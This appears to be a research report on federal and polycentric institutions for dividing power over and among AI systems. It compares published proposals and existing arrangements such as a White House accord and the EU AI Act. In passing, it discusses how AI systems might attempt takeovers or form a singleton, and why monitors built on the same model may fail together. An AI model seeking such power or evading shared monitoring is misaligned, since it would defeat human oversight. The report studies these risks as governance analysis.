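# Federal and distributed institutions for sharing power among AI systems and people

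## What is a federal order, and what are the alternatives?

A federal order divides power between a common authority and the parties that form it, so that each side keeps some powers the other cannot take away. Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States are familiar examples. Each has a national government alongside states or cantons that make final decisions on some subjects. Some writers now ask whether the same design could govern advanced AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), for example, draws on federalism and the separation of powers for a scheme in which people, states, companies and AI systems would check one another.

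This report covers both power over AI (who may train the most capable systems, run them or switch them off) and the power that AI systems exercise themselves, as they already do when they screen job applicants or decide on loans. In both cases, the fear is that one company, one government or one machine will end up in control. Dividing power is an old remedy, but critics have long objected that power tends to become concentrated again.

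### Five kinds of order

A federal order differs from its alternatives mainly in how many parties hold power that no one else can revoke, and in whether public rules that are the same for everyone bind all of those parties, including the strongest.

The word "revoke" is important because someone can make many decisions and still hold power that others can take away. The manager of a supermarket branch may decide a great deal in a week, but head office can overrule or dismiss her at any time.

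| Order | Who holds power that no one else can revoke? | Do public rules bind all the holders? | An example from housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised order | One authority | No, since that authority can change the rules | A hotel, where the manager assigns the rooms and can reassign them |
| Confederation (league) | Each member | Yes, for as long as the members consent | Neighbours who share the upkeep of a private road, any of whom can stop paying |
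| Federation | The centre and each member | Yes | A block of flats, where owners control their flats, an association controls the roof and stairs, and neither can rewrite the deed alone |
| Feudal order | Many parties, unequally | No, only private bargains that differ from pair to pair | A landlord who lets a house to a head tenant, who sublets the rooms on terms of his own |
| Bare balance of power | Several parties | No | Neighbours with no agreement at all, who behave because the others could retaliate |

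The housing examples are misleading in one respect, because courts and police can enforce any lease or deed, but no similar authority exists above states. An order for AI that spanned several countries would have to provide its own enforcement or operate without any.

In a centralised order, one authority holds final power and can revoke any power it delegates, even if local offices do most of the work. Political scientists call a country of this kind a unitary state; France and Japan are examples.

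A confederation, or league, is a union whose central body can act only through its members and depends on their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists six typical features, though a confederation need not have them all. Members may legally leave. The central body has only the authority that members delegate to it, and on many issues a single member can veto its decisions. Those decisions bind member governments but not their citizens directly. The central body has no taxes or elections of its own, and members never give up authority permanently. By these criteria, the American states formed a confederation from 1776 to 1787, Switzerland was one until 1847, and the European Union is mostly one, with several federal features.

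A federation is an order in which a centre and its members each hold entrenched powers that neither can change alone. The centre is the common authority of the union, and a member is any party that joins while keeping powers of its own. (Names are a poor guide here. Switzerland still calls itself a confederation, though it has been a federation since 1848, and the "federation" of free states that Immanuel Kant proposed for perpetual peace had no coercive power and was really a league.)

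In a feudal order, the parties hold power privately and unequally, and bargains between superiors and dependants connect them. Historians dispute whether medieval Europe ever had such a system, but the type is clear enough to compare with the others. A bare balance of power has no such bargains. Several parties hold power that no one can revoke, and only fear of the others restrains each of them.

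Two other terms apply across the categories in the table. Polycentric governance is rule by several independent decision-making bodies that adjust to one another, with or without a central authority. Federations are therefore polycentric, as are many looser arrangements. A singleton is a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order, whether a person, a group or an AI. Some people expect that once AI is powerful enough, only a singleton could keep the peace for long.

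### Four tests of a federation

Much later work on federalism starts from the definition that the political scientist William Riker gave in 1964. As quoted in *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004), it has three conditions: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each is autonomous in at least one area, and something guarantees that autonomy. Bednar (2007), in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism*, uses three slightly different conditions: a geopolitical division into units, independence between the units, and direct governance by each level. With one addition from John Stuart Mill, these definitions yield four tests that do not depend on territory.

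Each member of a federation must have final authority over at least one subject. In *Federalism as an institutional doctrine*, Da Silva (2023) defines federalism minimally as a method of allocating final authority over subjects such as crime or health care so that at least two bodies have some. The centre must also be unable to abolish a member. In *The Robust Federation*, Bednar adds that independence generally rests on separate elections, though it may be possible on a non-democratic basis. That possibility matters if companies are to be members, since the public doesn't elect their directors.

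A federal order also needs a centre that can act directly on people, but only within listed powers, so that it does not take over its members. The centre of a league relies on member governments to carry out its decisions, whereas a federal centre can tax, inspect or prosecute people itself. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton pressed for this change in the American constitution of 1787, after the earlier union had proved too weak to enforce its own laws. A common body for AI would meet this requirement if it could send its own inspectors into a data centre, rather than only ask the host government to send some.

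The division must also be entrenched, meaning that neither side can alter it alone. Many arrangements that look federal fail this condition. David Hume's plan for a perfect commonwealth gave its provinces several powers and a share in central decisions, but the central bodies could always overrule provincial laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the plan was not federal.

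*A Political Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn, 1999) borrows an example to show the benefit of deciding locally. Of 100 citizens, 60 want a policy and 40 oppose it, so a single national decision leaves 40 unhappy. Suppose one province has 50 supporters and 10 opponents, and another has 10 supporters and 30 opponents. If each province decides for itself, only 20 people are unhappy. A central government could achieve the same result by ordinary law, but without entrenchment it could later revoke the arrangement. Bednar therefore holds that decentralisation alone offers no structural defence against tyranny, whether by an autocrat or by a majority.

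Finally, a federal order needs a means of settling disputes. Mill wanted "an umpire independent of both" governments. Neither Riker nor Bednar includes one in the definition, and *Federalisms* (Bednar 1997) treats an independent court as a feature that founders usually add to the basic federal structure. There is still a practical case for counting an umpire as a test. No list of powers covers every case, and a centre that judges its own disputes can move the boundary by interpretation, which defeats the purpose of entrenching it. But many scholars detect a centralising tendency in federal courts, and Bednar and colleagues think that courts alone probably cannot protect the division of powers.

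According to an older argument, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, a true federation is impossible because sovereignty cannot be divided. Somebody always has the final word, so every supposed federation is really either a centralised state or an alliance. Bednar and colleagues answer that an ultimate authority may exist on paper but matter little if the conditions for invoking it are improbable enough. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states can together rewrite nearly anything in the constitution. That combination could be called the sovereign, but it acts too seldom to govern from day to day.

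The tests leave some cases unclear, and Filippov and colleagues doubt that any definition sorts states cleanly, because every government allows some local discretion and every federation has some central control. The division of revenue does not separate federations from other states either. In 1997, governments below the national level took 52.3 per cent of all government revenue in Canada and 6.0 per cent in Belgium, though both countries are federations.

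### What stability means

An order is stable if its division of authority survives shocks without conquest, break-up or takeover by one party. A shock might be a war, a depression, or a sudden jump in one member's strength.

On this definition a durable tyranny counts as stable, because the allocation of power has survived if one ruler or party still holds all authority after a century of wars and successions. That sounds perverse, and Filippov and colleagues call a state stable only if it adapts in a relatively peaceful, constitutional and democratic way. They had little interest in finding institutions that would have steadied the Soviet Union. Their definition is reasonable for a book on designing democratic federations, but it would bias a comparison of federal and centralised orders, since a free order would be more stable by definition. It would also leave out the case that people worried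 about AI fear most, a bad order that nobody can ever get rid of.

A state can remain federal in name after it stops dividing power between the centre and the regions. *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation*, a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog for constitutional lawyers, describes how Russia's regime has outlasted the federal division of power, turning regional governors into agents of the centre since 2000 while keeping the federal structure as cover. Moscow abolished direct elections for governors in 2004 and restored them in 2012 with a filter that screens candidates for loyalty.

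A federation can also change without losing stability. Since 1800, the United States has acquired directly elected senators, a national income tax and a Supreme Court that can strike down federal laws. In 1902, its local governments raised $1.30 for each dollar of national revenue; by the time of *Designing Federalism*, they raised about $0.40. Filippov and colleagues still call the country a stable federation, its civil war aside, because most of these changes happened gradually and by established rules. The line between agreed adjustment and seizure of power is often unclear, even to the people involved.

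Federations most often fail from within. The centre may encroach by taking powers that belong to the members, or a member may shirk by enjoying the union's benefits while failing in its duties to it. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) calls these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism. They are hard to solve together because a centre strong enough to punish every shirker is also strong enough to encroach. Bednar adds burden-shifting, a close relative of shirking in which members push the union's burdens onto one another through quarrels over taxes, trade or the siting of industry. In her model, identical selfish preferences are enough to cause these problems, even if the member governments don't dislike each other. *The Federal Problem* (Bednar, 2008) argues that the incentive to break the division of powers is inescapably built into the structure, and that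 careful design can only reduce the scale of the breaches.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, federations tend to drift either towards disintegration or towards a unitary state. Secession, the departure of a member, is the more visible failure. Yugoslavia ended that way, and the United States nearly did in 1861. Members of a league usually have a right to leave, so a single exit may break no rule, though it can still ruin the union.

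Domination by one member is easier to miss, because it can happen without any change in formal powers. If one member is so strong that the others dare not oppose it, it controls the common institutions. Mill therefore made rough equality of strength a condition of any federation. He also required that no member be powerful enough to defend itself without the union.

Bednar sets aside the remaining threat, outside attack, because an invasion can destroy any polity whatever its constitution, though she allows that weak federations might be more susceptible. A comparison between kinds of order has to include it, because if divided governments decide too slowly to defend themselves, that counts against them as much as secession does.

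### Members and terms in the case of AI

The candidates for membership in a federal order for AI are frontier developers, states, the public, and AI systems themselves. Frontier developers are the companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, where training means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use nearly the same list, but with "Enterprises" in general instead of frontier developers. They include AI because of what some systems do in society, and state that this neither attributes personhood to those systems nor settles whether they are conscious. They also limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves out much of the world where AI is being developed.

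Most federations have territories as members, and Bednar's criteria require this. An older and broader tradition also includes other kinds of members. In 1603, Johannes Althusius counted families and guilds among the units of a federal order, and in the early twentieth century Karl Renner and Otto Bauer worked out a form of self-government for cultural minorities who lived scattered among other people. Filippov and colleagues ask in passing why members could not be occupations or language groups, and suggest that new communications technology could make geography matter less.

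Revocable power is probably a bigger difficulty than territory. Of the four candidates, only states clearly hold power that no one else can revoke. A developer exists under the law of some state, which can regulate it, break it up or nationalise it. The public acts mostly through elections and courts inside states. An AI system's developer or operator has the right to retrain it or switch it off, so its authority is delegated, like the branch manager's. For any of these three to become a full member, whoever can now revoke its power would have to give up that ability.

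AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Neither has an agreed test, so people who claim that AGI has arrived, or is decades off, often use different thresholds. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the research better. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion", as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount. The speed of such a process is a problem for a federation. Provinces do not double in strength within a year, so founders could check for Mill's rough equality once and expect it to hold for a while, but it might not hold for long among AI developers.

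Federated learning shares the vocabulary of federalism, but it is a technique for training one model on data that stays in many places, such as phones or hospitals. Each site uses its own data to work out an adjustment to the model, and a server averages the adjustments and sends back the result. One company can own the server, choose the model and drop any participant, so authority can be wholly centralised even though the data is not. The dispute between American states and the federal government over AI law also shares the vocabulary, but it takes place inside an existing federation and concerns which level of government may regulate the industry. Either side could win without giving developers, foreign states or AI systems any entrenched powers under common rules.

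## What has been proposed or set up for advanced AI?

Proposals for sharing power over AI range from rules for one online marketplace to a framework for all of civilisation, and the broader ones are vaguer. Governments and companies have also set up arrangements, but few are federal. In those few, the members are states, and AI developers are subject to the rules without being members.

### Rules among organisations and communities

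The smallest case is when one company's AI has to deal with another's. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and try again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, sorts groups of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two of them.

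Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any rule at will, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace. Each governs its own agents, but all accept a participation agreement and use common infrastructure. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties on the internet and no authority covers both sides, so each side treats the other as untrusted until it has checked. Participants can still voluntarily adopt common standards, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance.

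A company can move from one tier to another without noticing. For example, it may build a help service for human customers and control every agent in it. If a customer then sends her own agent to ask questions, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

The members of the federated tier are organisations, and the centre is whoever keeps the shared rules. Participants may agree on these rules among themselves or accept them from a mediating party, and the two arrangements are very different. If the owner of a marketplace writes the rules and can rewrite them at any time, the order is centralised. If every participant has to consent to a change, it is a league. It would be a federation only if the owner and the participants each had powers that the other side couldn't alter. Reid and colleagues leave out cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. That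 is a sensible limit for a technical framework, but it excludes shirking, one of the two standard ways in which federations fail.

Their work is more useful for explaining why human institutions won't transfer directly to AI. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent with a temporary identity. Agents can also act faster than any human supervisor can follow, and a flaw in a specification recurs in every copy made from it. Agents built on the same underlying model share its blind spots, so they may all agree on a wrong answer. This is a problem for any scheme in which many AI systems check one another, because ten monitors from ten organisations may catch little more than one would if they all run on the same model.

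A larger proposal would put local institutions in charge of AI across a whole country. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) objects that the same firm trains a model, owns the machines it runs on and revises the rules for users on its own. Moving the model to the user's laptop changes little if the maker can still revise the model's permissions.

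Stanger asks for four guarantees. People would have to prove who and where they are before using dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, while other capabilities stayed open to everyone. Operators could prove what software their machines run but could not read what users do on them. Local stewards, connected by open protocols, would run the parts of the system so that no company controlled the whole. Users could take their accumulated history to another provider, as they can take a phone number to another carrier. Because she considers a person who cannot leave to be a subject rather than a citizen, Stanger thinks this last guarantee turns the other three into rights.

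The members would be libraries, union branches, congregations and similar bodies. Each would host a small AI system that Stanger calls a Kami, a term she takes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. A county historical society, for example, might keep one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and cites the box and folder each time. The Kami's charter would cap its computing power and last three years, after which the Kami would shut down unless the society's board voted to renew it. Stanger estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full system $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The full system's annual cost would be about 2 per cent of what the industry now spends on infrastructure each year.

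She writes that none of this is hypothetical because Taiwan already does it, but her evidence mostly concerns public consultation. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 citizens, recruited by a text-message lottery, how platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. After discussion, support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points, and nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. New legislation followed within months. The exercise is good evidence that ordinary citizens can weigh trade-offs and influence a law, but weak evidence that thousands of locally governed AI systems could work together, which nobody has tried.

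Stanger's plan is vaguest about the centre. Someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, check identities and maintain the protocols. She wants civil society to found and govern the system, with technical help from universities, but she doesn't name a body to do these jobs. She also doesn't explain how a union of libraries would bind the companies that train the most capable models.

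### Designs for a whole society

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe the centre in much more detail. They count an AI system as an actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Each of the four actors can hold five kinds of power: economic power over resources, epistemic power over data and what is accepted as fact, narrative power over how people interpret those facts, authoritative power that rests on consent, and physical power. AI's epistemic and narrative power is currently the most obvious, but it can lead to the other kinds, since whoever controls the data gains an advantage in markets, in setting the political agenda and in aiming weapons.

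The scheme distributes some mechanisms and centralises others. Local communities could veto an AI deployment after an assessment of its effects, and open-source, public and private developers would compete. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and an AI system's authority to decide would lapse unless somebody renewed it. Among the centralised mechanisms, the law would require those who deploy AI to act in the interest of the people it affects. Independent bodies could compel evidence, and AI would be barred from any part in certain decisions, such as criminal sentences or asylum claims. The public would also own some AI infrastructure to avoid depending entirely on companies.

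Authority could shift between the two layers. It might move to the centre for a time if AI capabilities advanced quickly and created risks for the whole system, and it would move back if the rules became too rigid. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want preset triggers for these shifts, such as a threshold for market concentration, but they give no numbers. They also don't say who would decide that a trigger has been met, which would be the most important power in the scheme, and they don't describe an assembly in which the four actors would vote.

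The scheme's checks among the actors are lopsided. The state can ban an AI system, nationalise its maker or switch it off. The examples of AI's checks on the other actors include outpacing regulation, manipulating people's choices and displacing workers. These are harms, whereas a check in James Madison's sense is a lawful power to stop somebody. The scheme gives AI systems no such powers. Whether they could hold them as members is a separate question.

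To judge whether the balance is right, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues score a society on stability, meaning whether the system can hold together, and aspiration, meaning whether it is worth holding together, which they would estimate from measures such as the rate of new start-ups, the geographic spread of computing power and public trust. A society that scores high on both has "High Potential". One with only stability is "Surviving not Thriving", one with only aspiration is in "Creative Chaos", and one with neither is in "Fragile Collapse".

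This matrix is inconsistent. Their definition of stability requires that no actor hold too much power, yet they describe the stable but unambitious quarter as one in which power is concentrated. By that definition, such a society shouldn't score high on stability. The inconsistency matters because people disagree about whether a concentrated order can be stable.

They warn that large organisations that try federated AI governance risk "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They propose keeping the central bodies small and giving them high authority, while local bodies act as fast as the software does. That would probably reduce delay, but a small central body with a lot of authority is also well placed to encroach on the local bodies' powers.

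The most ambitious proposal, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, has no centre. This book chapter by Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann argues against building a singleton, even a benevolent one. One reason is that the attempt could start a war. If a nuclear-armed state thinks a rival will soon have an AI that can take over the world, it has a reason to strike first, even if such an AI is impossible. The other reason is that somebody would have to give the singleton the right goals, and philosophers haven't settled what those are for humans, let alone for other minds.

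Miller and colleagues would instead extend the system of voluntary cooperation that people already have. Its members would be people, organisations and AI systems of any kind, and a small set of fixed rules would take the place of a ruler. Their technical model is seL4, the core of an operating system. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post with a similar outlook, explains that each component in seL4 can reach only the parts of memory it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one component doesn't gain access to the rest. Miller and colleagues see the same principle in the American constitution, which gave officials only the power they needed for their jobs and set institutions against one another.

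AI agents might also be able to make promises that humans can't. Suppose Alice and Bob each tell an agent to hand over their part of a project once the other's part arrives. If both agents' code is open, Alice and Bob can each check beforehand what the other's agent will do. Miller and colleagues add that this could go badly for humans if AI systems' greater ability to bind themselves let them cooperate better than people can.

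Their argument depends on nobody being able to win by force. They argue that if an AI can get more resources only by trading, it is no threat and its goals hardly matter. They also admit that if one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, the general expectation that dealings will be voluntary can collapse. But they name no body that would stop it from growing, and rely instead on secure computers and on parties that watch one another, with weapons and machinery placed so that each holds the others in check. Their historical precedents do little to fill this gap. The list mixes federations such as Switzerland with leagues such as the Peloponnesian League, and includes post-war Japan, a unitary state.

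*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also lists the dangers of a world with many AI powers. More groups could launch devastating biological or cyber attacks, individual AI powers might keep attempting takeovers, and everyone could get stuck in a competition that harms them all. The paper concludes that such a world may still be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

### The case for a framework above local control

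A general objection to proposals with a weak centre or none is that they may leave nobody able to do necessary central tasks. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers considers what would happen if communities took over AI development from companies, as some activist groups want. Someone would have to pay for the computers, set and enforce technical standards, and settle disputes between communities over the use of data. Without subsidies or regulation to protect the communities' projects, large companies could also outcompete and absorb them. Chalmers argues that communities can't do any of this by mutual agreement, because they lack the money, technical capacity and legal authority.

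He also doubts that anyone can say which community should decide. One model may affect a content moderator in Kenya, a patient in Germany and a taxi driver in Ohio, but they don't live in the same place or belong to the same association. Even when the community is clear, the people who come to meetings are mostly activists, academics and professionals, so a well-organised minority can take over.

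In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw sums up the argument that local control works only if some wider framework coordinates the local bodies, limits what each may do and intervenes when they fail. Chalmers's model comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. Around Valencia in Spain, associations of farmers divide the water within each canal and watch their members. A tribunal above them, which has met weekly for at least five centuries, settles disputes between the associations.

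Chalmers would leave most questions about how AI is used to bodies with the relevant knowledge. Cancer doctors, for example, would govern AI in cancer medicine. States, alone or together, would handle a few larger problems, such as preventing the theft of frontier models and limiting dangerous capabilities. He opposes a single set of rules for everything else. A reader commented on the essay that Ostrom's farmers and fishermen wanted to preserve the resource they governed, whereas a profession might declare an AI tool unsafe to protect its jobs. This is a serious difficulty for his plan, because the people who know most about a job often risk losing it to AI.

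Of the proposals above, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' plan meets the objection best. Its central bodies could compel evidence, forbid certain uses and provide infrastructure, because the plan starts from a working state with courts and taxes. Above the state, the plan is much looser. Treaties and standards bodies would coordinate on catastrophic risks and basic rights, and countries could differ on most other things.

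The federated tier described by Reid and colleagues also has a framework, but it covers only the organisations that have joined, and the open tier has nothing comparable. Stanger's proposal partly answers the objection. Each library's board would set limits for its own AI system and could retire it, with funding from philanthropy or public money, but she describes no body above the boards that could settle disputes between them. The objection applies most strongly to Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, whose framework has rules but no authority able to enforce them against a strong member.

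Chalmers admits that under his remedy a handful of companies would still control the most powerful models, however many professional bodies there were. These bodies can only make the companies satisfy many demands at once. For example, a medical board might refuse to certify clinics that use a tool it considers unsafe, an insurer might charge those clinics more, and a public purchaser might reject the tool.

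### Existing arrangements and the four tests

The table applies the four tests of a federation to six arrangements that governments and companies have made or announced. Of the arrangements that pass any test, all but one pass because they belong to an older union of states. The exception is the dialogue between the United States and China, whose two parties were already sovereign.

| Arrangement | Do the members have final authority over something? | Can a centre act directly, within listed powers? | Is the division entrenched? | Is there an independent umpire? |
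|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | No | No |
| US early-access scheme | No | Only with the developer's consent | No | No |
| Developers' evaluator pledges | No | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Yes, both states | No | No | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | States yes, developers no | Yes | In the treaties, but not in the AI law itself | Yes |
| US state audit laws | States yes, developers no | Yes | In the constitution, but not for AI | Yes |

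Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach as self-regulatory. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. An internal team and an outside auditor would both check that the monitoring works.

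The companies set deadlines for these promises at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by that date.

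The accord still fails all four tests. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a company can leave. It sets up no common body with powers over the signatories. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but that is a group of officials from one government. Each company hires its own auditor. A good auditor may well find faults but has no authority to settle a dispute between the company and anyone else.

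Stanger, who wrote before the accord, gives Facebook's Oversight Board as an example of how such arrangements fail. Facebook set up the board in 2020 to rule on its content decisions, and eventually funded it with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger expects the same weakness in a proposal that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, to test models before release. Models would eventually have to pass before they could be deployed in the United States.

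The comparison with Facebook is a little unfair to that proposal. The law generally requires American brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which a government agency supervises, whereas Facebook's board had only the powers Facebook gave it. A compulsory testing body could act directly on developers, which the accord's auditors cannot do. But as a regulator, it would give developers no protected powers of their own, and Stanger is right that testing models does not let users leave or have a say.

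An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the early-access scheme. As Stanger describes it, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a model directly before release if the National Security Agency has designated it a "covered frontier model". The designation process is classified, and officials circulated the detailed rules privately to a few companies. The scheme is not entrenched, because a president acting alone can revoke an executive order.

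Some developers have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators with access to a company's offices and internal systems may learn far more than those who see only the finished model. But the company grants this access voluntarily and can end it, and the pledge gives evaluators no power to stop a release.

The United States and China have a dialogue on AI, and no one else can overrule either of them. But they have no common central authority, so there is no division of powers that either could entrench. This makes the arrangement even looser than a league.

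The European Union comes closest to a federal arrangement. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the company without going through a national government. Member states keep responsibility for national security, and the Court of Justice can settle disputes. The Commission's powers over AI are easier to change than the treaties behind this division, because a large enough majority of states can amend the Act together with the European Parliament, while changing the treaties requires the consent of every member state. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticize the Act for concentrating on particular uses of AI and paying less attention to who controls the technology further upstream.

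State laws that require audits of AI developers also operate inside a full federation, where federal courts settle disputes between the national and state governments and neither Congress nor the states can rewrite the constitution alone. But the constitution doesn't protect the states' power to regulate AI companies. Congress can override state laws on commerce that crosses state lines, which covers most of what these companies do. In both unions a developer can go to court like any other business, but lawmakers could take away any share of public power it had.

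## How could powers and votes be divided?

Hardly any existing arrangement for AI divides power federally, so a designer would have little to copy when deciding which powers the central body should hold, how to keep its officials from abusing them, and how many votes each member should have. Economists and constitutional thinkers have long studied such questions, mostly in relation to taxes, schools and pollution.

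### Which powers belong at the centre?

The usual starting point is subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should stay as local as possible. According to an article on E-International Relations, its core is a burden of proof on the central authority, which has to show why it should have a power. If it can't, the members keep that power. Da Silva (2022), in *Subsidiarity and the allocation of governmental powers*, objects that this settles little, because who should hold a power depends mostly on how people weigh the interests behind the principle, such as efficiency and self-government.

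The economist Wallace Oates proposed a more definite test in 1972. His decentralisation theorem, as *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises it, weighs two problems against each other. A central government tends to provide the same thing everywhere, even though places want different things, while local governments neglect how their choices affect their neighbours. If there are no such effects, local provision is better. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) turns this into a rule of thumb that each task should go to the lowest level of government whose territory includes both its benefits and its costs. A central government could in principle treat each place differently, but it rarely knows what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to act on that knowledge.

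Oates calls these guidelines, not firm principles, and spillovers don't always favour central control. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) points out that if local governments would spend more on a public good than a central government would, larger spillovers can strengthen the case for leaving it to them. Safety research might be an example, since everyone benefits if several members fund it generously and publish the results, even without a central programme.

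Very large training runs are the clearest candidate for central control. Once someone has trained a model, others can easily copy it, so one member's mistake or a theft can affect every member. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty that would require members to get approval for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but not for smaller runs. This power suits a federal design because it is narrow and has a measurable boundary. But better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so the centre would have to keep revising the threshold.

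The risks from dangerous capabilities also spill over to other members. If one member lets a company sell a model that helps people make pathogens, that member collects the revenue while everyone shares the risk. A common minimum standard makes sense here, and members could still be stricter. Oates finds little evidence for a further argument, that competition for business would generally drive standards down without a common minimum. After the Reagan administration passed some environmental duties to the American states in the 1980s, a handful of studies looked for such a race to the bottom. They found no fall in environmental quality or in spending on pollution control, and some signs of improvement. This is only mildly reassuring about pathogens, because even if most members kept their standards up, a single lax one could put everyone at risk.

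Most rules on how AI is used can stay local. If one country lets schools mark essays with AI and another forbids it, neither does the other much harm. Oates's rule is harder to apply when a company in one country uses AI to screen job applicants in another, because it assumes that costs and benefits fall in identifiable places. Members could agree that the law of the applicant's country applies.

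Sharing the gains probably requires a common authority. Oates's reason is that a town that taxes the rich heavily to help the poor may attract poor households and lose wealthy ones. He cites Jonah Gelbach's finding that welfare payments influenced where recipients in the United States moved, and that states paid less as a result. An AI company can probably change where it books its profits or builds its next data centre more easily than a household can move. The common authority would need a large budget, and Oates warned that the European Union's was too small for serious redistribution. But if the authority collected a large part of the income from AGI, control of it would be worth fighting over.

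### Separation of powers within the centre

Separation of powers divides the work of a single government among departments, usually a legislature, an executive and courts. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argues that because written limits alone won't keep the departments apart, each needs the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. Each department's members should therefore have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. Ambitious officials will then defend their own department's powers, which benefits the public even if the officials aren't especially virtuous.

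In an AI union, one body might set limits on training, another might inspect data centres, and a court might hear complaints. If the body that set the limits could also dismiss the inspectors or cut their salaries, the inspectors would not really be independent. Forethought's draft treaty has little separation of this kind. Members would use the same weighted vote to choose the company that builds AGI, judge which outside countries are in good standing, and decide when to deploy a model and how to enforce the rules.

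Separation of powers is a different safeguard from federalism. France is a unitary state with a separate parliament and courts, while Canada is a federation whose executive depends on a majority in parliament. Separation also does little to protect the members of a union if all the central branches want more power for the centre. Madison wanted both safeguards and called the combination a "double security".

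He also relied on size, because a large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom unite to oppress a minority. He expected Rhode Island, left to itself, to suffer repeated oppression by factions. A union of half a dozen frontier developers would be closer to Rhode Island, because three or four firms with the same commercial interest could easily form a majority.

### Votes and voting power

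A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a member's vote decides the outcome. A member has a "swing" in each possible group that has enough votes to pass a decision but would fall short without that member. The member's index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members.

Suppose A, B and C hold 45, 40 and 15 votes, and a decision needs 51. The winning groups are AB, AC, BC and ABC. Both members of each pair are essential, but no one is essential in ABC, because any two members are enough. That makes six swings, two for each member, so each has one third of the voting power even though A has three times as many votes as C.

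If the quota rises to 61, only AB and ABC can win, because A and C together have 60 votes and B and C have 55. A and B are essential in both winning groups, and C is essential in neither. A and B therefore each have a veto and half of the voting power, while C has none. Raising the quota, which may have looked like a way to protect small members, has left the smallest one without any voting power.

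Luxembourg was in C's position when the European Economic Community began. According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), from 1958 to 1972 Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could decide the outcome only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. On matters that didn't start with the Commission, at least four of the six states also had to agree. This gave Luxembourg some power because it could be the fourth state alongside the three large ones.

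Even so, the paper argues that Luxembourg was probably not powerless under the weighted rule. The index assumes that members act independently, but Luxembourg worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three settled their position among themselves and voted as a bloc, Luxembourg had as much power as either partner. Its prime minister also mediated when France boycotted the Council in 1965. A power index describes what the rules allow, without accounting for alliances or rivalries. This helps in designing voting rules but doesn't predict how much influence each member will have.

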